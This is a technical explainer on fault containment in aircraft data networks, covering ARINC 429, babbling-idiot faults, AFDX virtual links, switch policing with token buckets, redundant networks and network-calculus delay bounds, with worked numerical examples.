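# Network-level fault containment: AFDX virtual links, bus guardians and limits between AI services

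## Why a shared aircraft network needs protection from its own computers

Network-level fault containment means keeping one faulty computer from cutting off the others on the same network. Engineers have taken it furthest in aircraft, where computers move the control surfaces, run the engines and draw the cockpit displays, and must exchange readings and commands many times a second. Two methods are well established. AFDX (Avionics Full-Duplex Switched Ethernet), an adaptation of office Ethernet, limits the rate of each flow of messages. Time-triggered buses add a bus guardian, a device that lets a computer transmit only at its scheduled times. Companies that offer AI systems as online services also limit how much each client may send, so the aircraft designs are of some interest as a precedent. Aircraft came to need these methods fairly recently, because for decades their computers shared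 very little.

### From private wires to a common network

In the older, federated arrangement, each function of the aircraft, such as autopilot, autothrottle or weather radar, has its own computer in its own box. One supplier delivers the box with its hardware and software, and mechanics replace it whole, which is why it is called a line replaceable unit. According to Pautet's lectures on avionics (2020), such an aircraft has 20 to 30 computers and more than 100 km of cable. Counts vary with what one calls a computer. Aviation Today's *Europe's Vision of Future Avionics* (2006) reports up to 50 systems and 100 processor boxes on a large jet.

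Most of these boxes exchange data over ARINC 429, a wiring and signalling standard from the late 1970s. *The Evolution of Avionics Networks* (Fuchs, 2012) describes an ARINC 429 line as a shielded, twisted pair of wires up to about 90 metres long, with one sender and up to 19 receivers. Data travels one way, in 32-bit words, at either 12 to 14 or 100 kilobits per second. A receiver that has to answer needs a second line, on which it is the sender.

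*Time-accurate Middleware for the Virtualization of Communication Protocols* (Scarduelli, Bourdil and colleagues, 2018) calls this a private line, with its whole bandwidth always available and no competition between senders. Suppose the transmitter in the radio altimeter breaks and sends garbage without pause. The boxes on its wire lose their height reading and have to cope with the garbage, but every other sender's wire works as before. Separate wires provide this protection without any extra design. They also make faults easy to find, since a dead link means that either the box or the line is broken.

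Connecting each computer directly to the others takes a lot of wire. In *Data Network Evaluation Criteria Handbook*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2009) estimate that one-way links between every pair of N nodes would take about N² links. The exact count is 30 × 29 = 870 for 30 computers and 9,900 for 100. A real ARINC 429 aircraft needs far fewer, because one line can serve 19 receivers and many boxes have no data to exchange, but the amount of cabling still grows steeply as more functions depend on each other's data. Separate boxes are also wasteful in other ways. Fuchs points out that each must have its own spare memory and processing power for future software, and that changing only the software means certifying the whole unit again.

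Integrated modular avionics eliminates much of this. Several functions run as programs on the same computers, and the computers share a network. According to Aviation Today's *Boeing 787* (2005), the aircraft's common core system hosts up to 80 functions and replaced more than 100 separate units, and Boeing promised avionics 2,000 pounds (907 kg) lighter than earlier generations. The size of the weight saving is less certain than that figure suggests. Boeing (2004) spoke of "thousands of pounds" years before the aircraft flew, while GE Aviation, which later made the core, credits it with removing hundreds of pounds of wire. Boeing's figure covers a whole system and GE's covers only its wiring, so they need not conflict, and nobody seems to dispute that the system saves weight.

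Aircraft systems that share a bus (the common channel and the electronics that run it) lose the protection that separate wiring gave them. *A Comparison of Bus Architectures for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 2001) uses the term partitioning for restoring the barriers between them. Good partitioning can also reduce certification costs. An autopilot must meet the strictest level of software assurance, which makes every extra feature expensive, but if its self-test program runs behind a partition, that program can meet a lower level at lower cost. In principle, a manufacturer could also certify an autothrottle by itself and then install it beside an automatic landing system and a coffee maker, confident that it will behave the same.

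Bad partitioning is dangerous because it lets faults spread. Driscoll and colleagues sort total system failures into three classes: the spare units run out, a part that everything depends on fails, or a fault spreads because nothing contains it. In their experience, the third is the most common.

### Saying which faults the network must survive

A network's fault hypothesis states which kinds of fault the design must tolerate, how many at once, and how quickly one may follow another. Without it, a claim that the network stops faults from spreading means little. The Time-Triggered Architecture (TTA), a bus design from the Technical University of Vienna, assumes a single fault at a time and at most one new fault in every two rounds of its transmission schedule. If faults exceed these limits, TTA guarantees nothing, although designers of such systems usually provide a fallback in which each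 node (a computer attached to the network) controls its own brake or actuator with whatever data it still has.

Engineers count failures by fault containment unit, a part of the system that can fail independently of the other parts. Independence is expensive because it generally requires separate power supplies as well as physical and electrical isolation, and Rushby notes that car makers often compromise on it where aircraft makers do not. If two units each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and nothing links their failures, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion. If they share a power supply that fails once in a million hours, they are about ten thousand times more likely to fail together.

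Rushby's fault hypotheses cover only physical faults, caused by damage, ageing, defective parts, cosmic rays or electromagnetic interference. They don't cover design errors, which developers have to exclude through verification and certification because a second copy of a program contains the same errors as the first.

Among physical faults, the most important distinction for a shared network is between value faults and timing faults. A node with a value fault sends wrong data at the right time, such as an incorrect altitude, while a node with a timing fault sends too early, too late or not at all, whatever the content. On a private line, either fault harms only the boxes that use the data. On a shared line, a value fault still harms only those boxes, and they can often catch it by comparing several sources. But a timing fault there can destroy other nodes' messages, including those needed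 for the comparison.

Faults also differ in how easily other nodes can detect them. Rushby uses a classification by Thambidurai and Park. A manifest fault is one that other nodes reliably detect, such as a node falling silent. A symmetric fault may be hard to notice, but it looks the same to every receiver. An arbitrary fault, which engineers also call a Byzantine fault, is unconstrained and may look different to different receivers. For example, a weak transmitter may put out a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, which some nodes read as 0 and others as 1. Rushby says Byzantine faults have turned up in several systems that people monitored closely enough, though some dismiss them as a theorist's invention.

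The harder the fault, the more equipment it takes to survive it. One algorithm for keeping the clocks of n units in agreement tolerates *a* arbitrary, *s* symmetric and *m* manifest faults at the same time, provided that

n > 3a + 2s + m

Two units are enough to survive one manifest fault, three to survive a symmetric fault, and four to survive an arbitrary one. With four units, the designers no longer have to argue that a broken part will fail in a convenient way.

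The easier course is to make every fault detectable. A fail-silent node either sends correct messages or sends nothing. SAFEbus, which links computers inside the Boeing 777's information management system, comes close to this by pairing its network interfaces. The two interfaces in a pair check each other, and both go offline if they disagree. But fail-silence remains an assumption until someone shows that the checks catch every fault. If nobody can show that, the rest of the design has to tolerate the faults they miss.

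### The babbling idiot

Network designers most fear a node that transmits when it should not, in the worst case constantly. This fault is called a "babbling idiot". On a plain bus, all nodes share the same wires, and two signals sent at once mix into something no receiver can decode. A node that never stops sending therefore spoils every message from the other nodes, even if they are all working correctly.

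Babbling can also defeat the rules that some buses use for taking turns. On CAN (Controller Area Network), which is common in cars, each message begins with a number, and when several nodes start sending together, the lowest number wins. A faulty node that keeps sending a very low number wins every time, and the other nodes wait indefinitely. Its messages are well-formed, so nothing on the wire looks damaged. Adding a second cable does not solve the problem by itself, because in designs such as TTA each node drives both copies of the bus and can babble on both.

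A minor fault can turn a node into a babbler. In the original form of Ethernet, where all nodes share one cable, a node checks that the line is quiet before it sends. If its receiving circuit fails, the line always seems quiet, and the node transmits over the others. Driscoll and colleagues list this among the scheme's well-known defects. They also report a transmitter for MIL-STD-1553, a military data bus, that produced a perfectly formed signal with no input. Receivers may therefore accept babble as a genuine message.

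Network overload has also stopped equipment outside aviation. In August 2006 both recirculation pumps of Unit 3 at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama stopped, and the operators had to shut the reactor down manually. *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the loss to excessive traffic on a shared 10-megabit Ethernet, which had made the pump controllers unresponsive. A controller in the water-treatment system failed at the same moment. The plant's owner never established whether that controller had caused the excess traffic or failed because of it, so the incident is stronger evidence that a flood of traffic can disable equipment than that a single faulty device can cause one. The NRC does mention documented cases elsewhere in which one device with a memory fault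 flooded a network and locked up the other devices. The owner disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting the reactor, and its corrective actions included firewalls to limit the traffic that could reach them.

### Sending on events or by the clock

How easily babble can be distinguished from proper traffic depends on what triggers a node to send. In an event-triggered system, a node sends when something happens, such as a change in a sensor reading. In a time-triggered system, it sends at times fixed in advance. For example, it might read a sensor and broadcast the value 20 milliseconds after the start of each cycle, whether or not the value has changed.

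Rushby prefers time-triggered buses to event-triggered ones for integrated critical systems. In an event-triggered design, events can occur at several nodes at once, so the nodes compete for the bus. Shared Ethernet decides at random which node sends first, which gives only a probable delivery time in normal use and no assurance once something is faulty. CAN decides by priority. The highest-priority message waits at most for the message already being sent, but all others wait longer as the load grows, and there is no limit on the load a faulty node can create. ARINC 629, a bus used on the Boeing 777, makes each node pause after sending before it can compete again, but delay still varies with load. BMW's Byteflight adds reserved slots for critical messages, which Rushby observes makes the design nearly time-triggered anyway.

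On a fully time-triggered bus, engineers resolve all competition for the bus when they draw up the schedule, so they can check the consequences in advance. Each node holds a copy of the schedule and a clock synchronized with the others. Because the time of sending identifies the sender and the receivers, messages need no addresses. This makes them shorter and prevents a faulty node from posing as another by sending a false address. The schedule also makes faults easier to contain. A sudden burst of messages in an event-triggered system may be a fault or an emergency, but on a time-triggered bus any transmission outside a node's slot is an error, so a simple device can block it without interpreting its content.

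A fixed schedule makes the network less flexible, though designers can recover some flexibility by storing several schedules, such as one for startup and one for cruise. The clocks must also stay synchronized when some of them are faulty. The schedule alone cannot stop a node with a broken interface from transmitting in another node's slot.

Rushby's argument against letting nodes compete for one medium holds, but he overstates it when he calls time triggering the only choice for safety-critical systems. AFDX avoids that competition without a common timetable, by giving each node its own cable to a switch and limiting each flow. A few years after Rushby wrote, Keller (2007), in *The coming revolution in commercial avionics data networking*, reported that AFDX would replace or supplement ARINC 429 on the Airbus A380 and the Boeing 787.

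### One failure in a billion hours

For functions whose failure could be catastrophic, the usual requirement is a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion hours. Rushby derives the figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 = 9.9 million, or about 10⁷ flight hours

No fault must cause the loss of an aircraft during the fleet's lifetime of 10⁷ flight hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways. Each of these 100 failure conditions can then occur at a rate of at most 1 / (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour. A bus that carries several such functions needs a lower failure rate, and Rushby asks for 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If all 100 conditions occurred at their maximum rate, the fleet could expect about one loss in its lifetime, and the chance of none would be only about 37 percent.

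No single electronic part comes near the required rate of one failure in a billion hours. Kopetz (2013), in *Deterministic Networks*, works with components that fail about once in a million hours, which is a thousand times too often. As an illustration, if a network had 50 nodes with that failure rate, its nodes would fail about 500 times over the life of Rushby's fleet. If one in 500 of those failures made a node babble on an unprotected bus, the fleet could expect to lose a whole network once, with every function on it. Testing alone cannot rule that out, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous running for one unit. Designers need a mechanism that stops a babbling node however it has failed.

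Two kinds of protection are in use. The first limits rate. AFDX assigns each declared flow, called a virtual link, a maximum message size and a minimum interval between messages, and the switch discards whatever exceeds the allowance. Aviation Today's *Deterministic Ethernet for Avionics* (2008) likens a virtual link to a single ARINC 429 bus. The comparison is a good one because a babbling sender can use up only its own allowance, much as it once filled only its own wire. The second kind limits transmission times. A bus guardian, which has its own access to the schedule and the time, sits between the node and the shared channel and lets the node transmit only during its slot.

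## How AFDX limits each flow at the sender and at the switch

AFDX replaces the private wires of ARINC 429 with reservations on shared ones. Before the aircraft flies, its designers declare every data flow, with its sender, receivers and maximum rate. The sending computer and the switches both enforce that rate. Airbus developed the scheme for the A380, and ARINC published it as an industry standard in *Aircraft Data Network Part 7 Avionics Full Duplex Switched Ethernet (AFDX) Network* (2005). The edition now in force is *Aircraft Data Network Part 7 Avionics Full-Duplex Switched Ethernet Network* (2009).

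According to Aviation Today, the AFDX network on the A380 connects about 120 pieces of equipment, which together perform 23 major functions. Scarduelli and colleagues describe a typical network as having more than 100 end systems (the network interfaces of the attached computers) and thousands of declared flows. It has two sets of eight switches because AFDX duplicates the whole network.

### Declaring a flow

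A virtual link runs one way, from one end system to a fixed set of receivers. Two numbers limit it. Lmax is the largest frame (a single Ethernet message) the link may carry, and it can be at most 1,518 bytes. The bandwidth allocation gap, or BAG, is the minimum interval between the starts of two consecutive frames, and it must be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 milliseconds. The link's maximum data rate is Lmax / BAG.

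ARINC restricts the BAG to powers of two because this makes end systems simpler to build, but the restriction wastes some capacity. A program that sends a frame every 50 ms needs a BAG of 32 ms, so its link reserves 56 percent more bandwidth than it uses. A program that sends once a second gets a BAG of 128 ms, the maximum.

Each frame also takes up 20 bytes' worth of time on the line that Lmax leaves out. Eight bytes announce the frame to the receiver, and a compulsory silence after it lasts as long as another 12. With these included, the largest virtual link that AFDX permits, with an Lmax of 1,518 bytes and a BAG of 1 ms, uses

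(1,518 + 20) × 8 bits / 1 ms = 12.3 Mbit/s

Without the 20 bytes, the figure would be 12.1 Mbit/s. Eight such links nearly fill a line running at the usual 100 Mbit/s. Most links are far smaller. Scarduelli and colleagues give an example from an Airbus flight management system, in which a keyboard sends to two flight managers (the programs that handle the planned route) and each flight manager sends to a cockpit display. The table compares those links with the largest and smallest possible ones.

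| Virtual link | Lmax (bytes) | BAG (ms) | Time on a 100 Mbit/s line per frame | Rate with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible | 1,518 | 1 | 123.04 µs | 12,304 kbit/s |
| Flight manager to display | 625 | 8 | 51.6 µs | 645 kbit/s |
| Keyboard to flight managers | 75 | 32 | 7.6 µs | 23.75 kbit/s |
| Smallest possible | 64 | 128 | 6.72 µs | 5.25 kbit/s |

### From the program to the wire

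When the flight manager has new figures for the display, it writes them to a port, an outlet that the end system provides for one kind of message. The end system adds addresses, a sequence number and a checksum. *Response time analysis in AFDX networks* (Gutiérrez, Palencia and González Harbour) puts these additions at 47 bytes, which leaves 578 bytes for data in a 625-byte frame. Longer messages, up to 8 kilobytes, go out in several frames.

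The frame then joins the queue of its virtual link. Each link has its own queue and its own regulator, which releases at most one frame per BAG, a technique called shaping. If a program hands over six frames at once on a link with a BAG of 8 ms, the last may leave as much as 48 ms later, plus a fraction of a millisecond for jitter and hardware delay. If the program keeps writing faster than the link can send, the queue fills, and the end system discards further frames and reports an error to the program. As long as the end system works, a runaway program disturbs only its own link, and the other virtual links on the same computer keep their full rates.

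Programs that share a virtual link don't have this protection from each other. ARINC advises against letting programs from different partitions share a link, but a single program may send several kinds of message over one, and a short urgent message can get stuck behind a long file. Optional sub-virtual links reduce this problem by splitting the link's queue into as many as four. The end system takes one frame from each non-empty queue in turn. The link still sends only one frame per BAG, so with four busy queues and a BAG of 8 ms, each queue sends one frame every 32 ms.

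Nelson writes in *ARINC 664p7 Traffic Shaping Features* that each sub-virtual link is guaranteed at least a quarter of the virtual link's bandwidth. Strictly, it is guaranteed at least a quarter of the turns to send, because the end system counts frames, and a queue of long frames sends more bytes than a queue of short ones. The switches play no part in this sharing and can limit only the virtual link's total traffic, because a frame carries the number of its virtual link but not of its sub-virtual link.

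All the virtual links of an end system leave through the same cable, one frame at a time. When several frames fall due together, some have to wait, and the spacing on their links becomes uneven. This unevenness is jitter. ARINC sets two limits on it, and the end system has to meet both:

jitter ≤ 40 µs + the sum, over all its virtual links, of (20 + Lmax) × 8 / line speed

jitter ≤ 500 µs

The 40 microseconds allow for variation in the hardware. The sum is the time needed to send one maximum-size frame from every link, which is roughly the longest wait if all these frames are due at once. For an end system with two links, with Lmax values of 625 and 125 bytes, the limit is 40 + 51.6 + 11.6 = 103.2 µs. With four links of the largest frame size, the total would be 532 µs, so the cap of 500 µs applies. The designers must then show that the end system schedules its frames well enough to stay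 below the cap.

### What the switch checks before it forwards a frame

Shaping depends on the end system, which can fail. An end system with a failed regulator may send frames at the full speed of the line, or nearly 149,000 of the smallest frames per second. The switch therefore checks every flow again, which engineers call policing. Heise, Gaillardet and colleagues (2015), in *Avionics Full Duplex Ethernet and the Time Sensitive Networking Standard*, a presentation by Airbus, describe shaping and policing as "two lines of defence". They list as an advantage that the network's predictable timing depends on the switches and not on how the attached computers behave.

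Each end system has its own cable to the switch, with separate wires for each direction, so a babbling end system can't garble other systems' signals as it would on a bus. Its frames meet other traffic only inside the switch, where they compete for the outgoing cables, so policing has to happen before that competition begins.

Most of the switch's checks concern the frame itself. The switch recomputes the checksum and discards the frame if the result doesn't match. It also discards frames that have an illegal length or exceed the Lmax of their link.

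The switch then reads the frame's destination address. In ordinary Ethernet this address identifies a machine, but in AFDX it contains the number of the virtual link, which the switch looks up in a table that the designers drew up in advance. For each virtual link, the table gives the one input port on which its frames may arrive, the output ports to which the switch must copy them, and its policing limits. If the number isn't in the table, or the frame arrived on the wrong port, the switch discards the frame.

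An office switch starts without such a table. It learns which machine is on which port by watching the traffic, forgets machines that have been silent for a while, and sends frames for an unknown machine to every port. ARINC rejects this because setting up a path on the fly causes an unpredictable delay. A fixed table also contains faults better. If an end system puts random link numbers in its frames, and the table allows two of the 65,536 possible numbers on its port, only about one frame in 33,000 passes this check. The end system also can't pose as another computer, because the table ties that computer's links to a different port.

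### The token bucket

The last check is on rate. For each virtual link the switch keeps an account, measured in bytes, which fills steadily up to a ceiling. Each frame that the switch admits costs something from the account, and a frame that the account can't cover is discarded on the spot. This is a token bucket, a standard method in packet networks. If S is Lmax + 20 (the largest frame with its overhead) and J is the jitter that the switch must allow for, then

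refill rate = S / BAG

ceiling = S × (1 + J / BAG)

The account starts full. If there were no jitter, it would hold exactly enough for one frame of the largest size and take one BAG to refill. The extra room allows for frames that are late for reasons outside the sender's control. For example, if the BAG is 8 ms and one frame leaves 0.5 ms late but the next leaves on time, they arrive 7.5 ms apart. Without the extra room, the switch would discard the second frame.

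ARINC offers two versions of the admission test, and a switch may use either or both:

- In the byte-based version, the switch admits a frame if the account holds at least the frame's actual size plus 20 bytes, and deducts that amount.
- In the frame-based version, the switch admits a frame if the account holds at least S, and deducts S however small the frame is.

The standard requires the switch to admit a frame if the account is greater than the required amount and to discard it if the account is less, but doesn't specify what to do if they are equal. The switch has to admit the frame in that case, because if J is zero, the account never rises above S, and a frame-based switch that required more than S would block the link forever. Scarduelli and colleagues do the same in their model of the algorithm, giving acceptance priority when the two amounts are equal.

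In the frame-based version S cancels out, because every credit and every charge is a multiple of it. In effect the account gains one frame per BAG. Over any period T, the switch admits at most

1 + (T + J) / BAG

frames, rounded down. The jitter allowance therefore determines how large a burst can get through. On the flight manager's link, with J at 0.5 ms and a BAG of 8 ms, two frames in immediate succession can never both pass. But ARINC requires switches to support jitter values of up to 10 ms, and on a link with a BAG of 1 ms that setting would let through a burst of 11.

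The byte-based version is looser. With J at 0.5 ms, the flight manager's account holds at most 685 bytes, and the smallest frame uses 84. A faulty end system that sends only such frames gets eight of them through at once and then an average of 7.7 per BAG, while the frame-based version would admit one. The number of bytes per second stays within the limit, but receivers must handle almost eight times as many frames as the designers planned for. *Leaky bucket algorithms in AFDX* (Yao, Qiu and Kwak, 2009) showed that the byte-based version cannot enforce the minimum interval between frames unless all frames on the link are the same size, in which case the two versions work identically.

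ARINC addresses this by also giving each byte-policed link a minimum frame size, and the switch discards smaller frames. This reduces the problem but eliminates it only if the minimum equals the maximum. The frame-based version seems clearly better for containing faults. It doesn't restrict a correct sender, which never sends more than one frame per BAG. ARINC leaves the choice open because the two versions suit different mathematical methods of proving that frames arrive on time.

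Byte-based policing also has to count each frame's 20 bytes of overhead. In *An event-driven link-level simulator for validation of AFDX and Ethernet avionics networks*, Vera-Soto, Villegas and colleagues (2023) expect Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN), a newer family of Ethernet standards, to succeed AFDX. The TSN rate meter leaves out these 20 bytes. In *PSFP in TSN Networks*, Ladeira, Boyer and colleagues (2026) found that a sender of small frames can then exceed its limit by up to 30 percent.

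The switch deducts nothing from the account when it discards a frame. If it did, a sender whose frames came slightly too close together would keep emptying its account and might never get another frame through. ARINC says the purpose is to hold a flow to its budget, not to cut it off. A babbling end system therefore keeps its normal share of the network for as long as it babbles.

### A babbling flight manager in numbers

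Suppose the flight manager's end system breaks and sends frames of 625 bytes to the display without pause. Each frame takes 51.6 µs on the line, so in one BAG of 8 ms the switch receives

8,000 / 51.6 = 155 frames

of which it should admit about one. The algorithm confirms this. S is 645 bytes, the account refills at 645 / 8 = 80.6 bytes per millisecond, and with J at 0.5 ms the ceiling is 685.3 bytes. If the account is full when the babbling starts, a frame-based switch acts as follows.

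| Time since first frame (ms) | Account before (bytes) | Switch's action | Account after (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 685.3 | admits | 40.3 |
| 0.052 | 44.5 | discards | 44.5 |
| 7.482 | 643.5 | discards | 643.5 |
| 7.534 | 647.7 | admits | 2.7 |
| 15.532 | 647.5 | admits | 2.5 |

The switch discards 145 frames between the first two admissions, because the account started with some jitter allowance. Once that is used up, it discards 154 frames for each one it admits, with an occasional extra discard because 155 frames take very slightly less than 8 ms. In the first second, about 19,380 frames arrive and the switch admits 126. The byte-based version gives the same result because all the frames are the same size. Counts on a real switch may differ by a frame or two each time, because ARINC allows it to measure time in steps of up to 100 µs.

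The babble enters the switch at 100 Mbit/s and leaves at about 0.65 Mbit/s, the rate the designers reserved for this link. If the end system babbles on all its links, the switch forwards the sum of their allowances. The flight manager has one other link, with an Lmax of 125 bytes and a BAG of 16 ms, which adds 0.07 Mbit/s. The designers include both allowances when they calculate the longest delay any frame can face, so the calculation still holds during the babble.

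Without policing, the babble alone would fill the 100 Mbit/s cable to the display. If other computers were sending the display another 20 Mbit/s, frames would pile up in the switch at that rate. ARINC requires each output port to have room for at least 512 frames, and at this frame size a 512-frame buffer would fill in about 0.13 seconds. The port would then have to discard about one frame in six, including good frames as well as babble. The frames that got through would be late because they had waited behind hundreds of others.

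### Why the second network does not help

Every AFDX network is duplicated as networks A and B, which have separate switches and, according to Heise and colleagues, separate power supplies and cable routes. By default, the end system sends each frame on both networks, at most 0.5 ms apart. The receiver passes on whichever copy arrives first and discards the other. It recognizes copies by their sequence number, which runs from 1 to 255 and then starts again at 1. A sequence number of 0 means the sender has just restarted.

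This arrangement protects against a broken cable or a failed switch, but not against a babbling end system. The end system is connected to both networks, and if the fault is upstream of the point where it copies its frames, it floods both. A third or fourth network would be flooded too. The receiver's check for duplicates wouldn't help either, since it happens only after the frames have crossed the network and used its capacity.

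Policing works because each switch does it separately, keeping its own account for each link and without relying on the sender. The first switch on network A and the first switch on network B each cut the babble to one frame per BAG. A faulty end system cannot change the switches' tables during flight.

Duplicating the network covers faults that policing can't. If a switch on network B gets stuck and keeps sending the same frame, the receiver can detect this from the sequence numbers. It checks each network separately and accepts a frame only if its number is one or two higher than that of the previous frame on that network, or if it is 0. In an example from ARINC, network B delivers frame 1 and then frame 9 five times. The receiver discards every copy of frame 9 and continues with the frames from network A.

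Even without a babbling switch, a frame can be lost when only one of the two networks drops it. Suppose network A loses frame 2 but is so much faster than network B that frame 3 arrives on A before the copy of frame 2 arrives on B. The receiver passes on frame 3 and must then discard the copy of frame 2, because it delivers frames only in ascending order. This can only happen if one network lags behind the other by about a BAG or more. ARINC uses a lag of 5 ms as an example, so this is a realistic concern for a link with a BAG of 1 ms, but hardly for one with a BAG of 32 ms.

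### What still gets through

Policing doesn't check the data in a frame. A flight manager that calculates a wrong position and sends it every 8 ms, in a frame of the right size, passes every check in the switch. The checksum doesn't reveal the error, because the sender computes it from the wrong data. The receiving program has to catch such value faults.

The switch also protects other virtual links from the babble, but not the one that carries it. If the flight manager's program still produces one good frame per BAG, that frame competes with about 154 bad ones for a single admission, and the switch can't tell them apart. The display will probably lose its data from this source. If the same computer runs other functions, the babble could block their data too. Their virtual links have their own accounts in the switch, but their frames share the cable from the end system, which the babble has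 filled.

As an exception, ARINC allows several virtual links to share a single account, even if they come from different computers, which weakens the protection further. The standard's example is software loading, where reserving a separate rate for every computer would be wasteful because they rarely load at the same time. One babbling link can use up the whole allowance, leaving the others with no guaranteed rate. ARINC states that sharing removes the separation between the links, and prefers one account per link for safety reasons.

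Faults in the switches are harder to contain, because the switches do the policing. Heise and colleagues say that every switch on the path checks each flow, so if one switch babbles, the next will limit it to the virtual links that normally arrive by that route. But no other switch checks the output of the last switch before the receiver. ARINC requires a switch to stop transmitting if it detects a serious fault in itself, such as a failed memory or processor test, but this makes the switch fail-silent only for faults that its own tests can find.

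A babbling switch can also defeat the receiver's sequence check. In *Formal Modeling and Analysis of AFDX Frame Management Design*, Anand, Dajani-Brown and colleagues (2006) modelled a sender, two networks and a receiver, and used a program to search all the model's possible behaviours. They found two ways a babbling network can do harm. If it delivers a false frame with the next expected number, the receiver accepts it and discards the genuine frame from the healthy network as a duplicate. If it delivers a false frame numbered 0, the receiver resets although the sender never restarted. Anand and colleagues propose that the receiver hold frames in a queue, so that it can compare the two networks before passing anything on, and that the sender repeat its reset message.

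The search shows that these failures are possible but doesn't measure how likely they are. In the model, a babbling network can deliver any sequence number. This would be harder for a real switch, because the checksum covers the sequence number and ARINC forbids switches to recompute the checksum. If a switch garbled frames at random, the checksum would almost always be wrong and the receiver would discard the frame. The more plausible danger is a switch that stores intact frames and sends them again later. Since the sequence numbers repeat after 255 frames, an old frame on a link with a BAG of 8 ms could fit the sequence again after about two seconds.

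The protection also depends on correct configuration tables. If the designers enter a BAG of 1 ms instead of 8 ms, the switch will let a babbling sender transmit eight times as much as they allowed for in their calculations. The duplicate network is unlikely to help, because ARINC has all the switches in the aircraft load the same configuration file. Each switch reads its own part, but an error in the design data would probably appear in the parts for both networks.

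## From rate limits to guaranteed delivery times

Because AFDX limits every flow, engineers can calculate, before the aircraft flies, the longest time any frame can take to cross the network. That time has three parts. The first is the time to put the frame on each cable, which depends only on the frame's length and the line speed. A 625-byte frame at 100 Mbit/s takes 51.6 µs. The second is the fixed time each switch needs to check the frame and move it to an output port. *Stochastic network calculus for end-to-end delays distribution evaluation* (Ridouard, Scharbarg and Fraboul, 2007) gives 16 µs for the switches Airbus uses. The third is the wait at the output port, where frames from many senders join one queue and leave in order of arrival.

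Only the time a frame waits in queues varies much. Bauer, Scharbarg and Fraboul point out in *Worst-case end-to-end delay analysis of an avionics AFDX network* that switches ended the collisions of shared Ethernet, but frames now compete in the switches' output queues. A frame waits only for the frames ahead of it, and the limits on the virtual links determine how many there can be.

Engineers calculate the longest wait with network calculus, a theory of worst cases in queues. *Experimental assessment of timing verification techniques for AFDX* (Boyer, Navet and Fumey, 2012) reports that Airbus's A380 network was certified this way.

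### Arrival curves and service curves

An arrival curve gives the most data that a flow can bring in any period of length t. For a virtual link, it is

α(t) = b + r × t

The burst b is one frame of the largest size (Lmax plus the 20 bytes of overhead), and the rate r is b / BAG. A service curve gives the least data that an output port is sure to have sent by time t after a queue starts to form. For a port that needs a time T to get going and then sends at line speed R, it is

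β(t) = R × (t − T), or zero while t is less than T

To find the longest delay, engineers add up the arrival curves of all the links that use the port and draw the total on the same graph as the service curve, with time on the horizontal axis. Any horizontal line across this graph stands for a certain amount of data. It crosses the arrival curve at the earliest moment that much data can have arrived, and the service curve at the latest moment by which the port must have sent it. The largest horizontal distance between the curves is the delay bound. With curves of this shape, the distance is largest at the very start, when every link delivers its burst at once:

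longest delay = T + (sum of all bursts) / R

This holds only if the port can keep up with incoming traffic in the long run, so *LUDB++* (Scheffler, 2026) requires the combined rate of all the links to be lower than the port's rate.

### Twenty links at one port

Suppose that 20 virtual links from 20 computers meet at one output port, each with an Lmax of 625 bytes and a BAG of 8 ms. Each burst is 645 bytes, or 5,160 bits, and a 100 Mbit/s line carries 100 bits per microsecond:

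longest delay = 16 + (20 × 5,160) / 100 = 16 + 1,032 = 1,048 µs

In this worst case, all 20 frames reach the port at the same instant. The last one waits 980 µs for the other 19 and then takes 51.6 µs to go out. The links bring only 12.9 Mbit/s on average, so the queue is sure to be empty about 1.2 ms after the burst. The largest vertical distance between the curves gives the longest possible queue, here just over 20 frames. Designers can use this to size the port's memory.

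The BAG does not affect this bound as long as the port can keep up, so the bound would be the same with a BAG of 2 ms or 128 ms. With a BAG of 1 ms, however, the links could send 103.2 Mbit/s, more than the line can carry, and there would be no bound.

### One link without a limit

The bound also disappears if the switch stops policing just one of the 20 links. That link is then limited only by the speed of its sender's cable, so its arrival curve rises at 100 Mbit/s. The other 19 links add 12.3 Mbit/s, but the port can send only 100 Mbit/s. The total arrival curve therefore rises faster than the service curve, and the horizontal distance between them grows without limit. Each second of babbling adds about 0.12 seconds to the delay, until the switch's memory is full.

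The guarantee is lost even if the unpoliced computer never babbles, because the designers no longer have a reliable arrival curve for it. They could use the limit its own end system applies, but then the guarantee for the other 19 links would hold only while the twentieth computer works correctly.

### From one port to a whole aircraft

Most frames cross more than one switch. A link's frames can bunch together on the way, because one frame may wait the longest possible time at a port and the next not at all. To calculate the delay at the second port, engineers therefore increase the link's burst by its rate times the longest delay at the first port. In the example above, the burst grows from 5,160 to 5,836 bits. Engineers repeat this port by port and add up the delays along each path. If the paths form a loop, each port's result depends on the others, so engineers need a different method.

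Switches can also undo the bunching. *Time-Sensitive Networking* includes a shaper that spaces out each flow's frames again at every port, which returns the burst to one frame. *Efficient Adaptive Bandwidth Allocation for Deadline-Aware Online Admission Control in Time-Sensitive Networking* (2025) bases its delay bounds on this shaper, citing a proof that the extra spacing doesn't lengthen the worst-case delay. AFDX switches discard frames that break the limit but don't space out the rest, so their designers have to allow for the growing bursts.

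Scarduelli and colleagues give delay figures for the Airbus flight management system used in the earlier examples. The system has five switches and twelve virtual links. A frame on the first link, from a keyboard to the two flight managers, takes 298 to 444 µs to cross the network, so other traffic can delay it by at most 146 µs. The link's BAG is 32 ms, so each frame arrives long before the next one leaves.

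An aircraft has about a thousand functions of this kind. The industrial network in *Existing offset assignments are near optimal for an industrial AFDX network*, by Li, Scharbarg and colleagues, has 123 end systems and 984 virtual links. A link can have many receivers, so there are 6,412 separate paths, 291 of which cross four switches. Boyer and colleagues describe a similar network from Thales with 6,501 latency limits to check, ranging from 1 to 30 ms. Their software checks them in one to ten seconds, depending on the method. Speed matters because, as Vera-Soto and colleagues note, engineers have to analyse every configuration separately.

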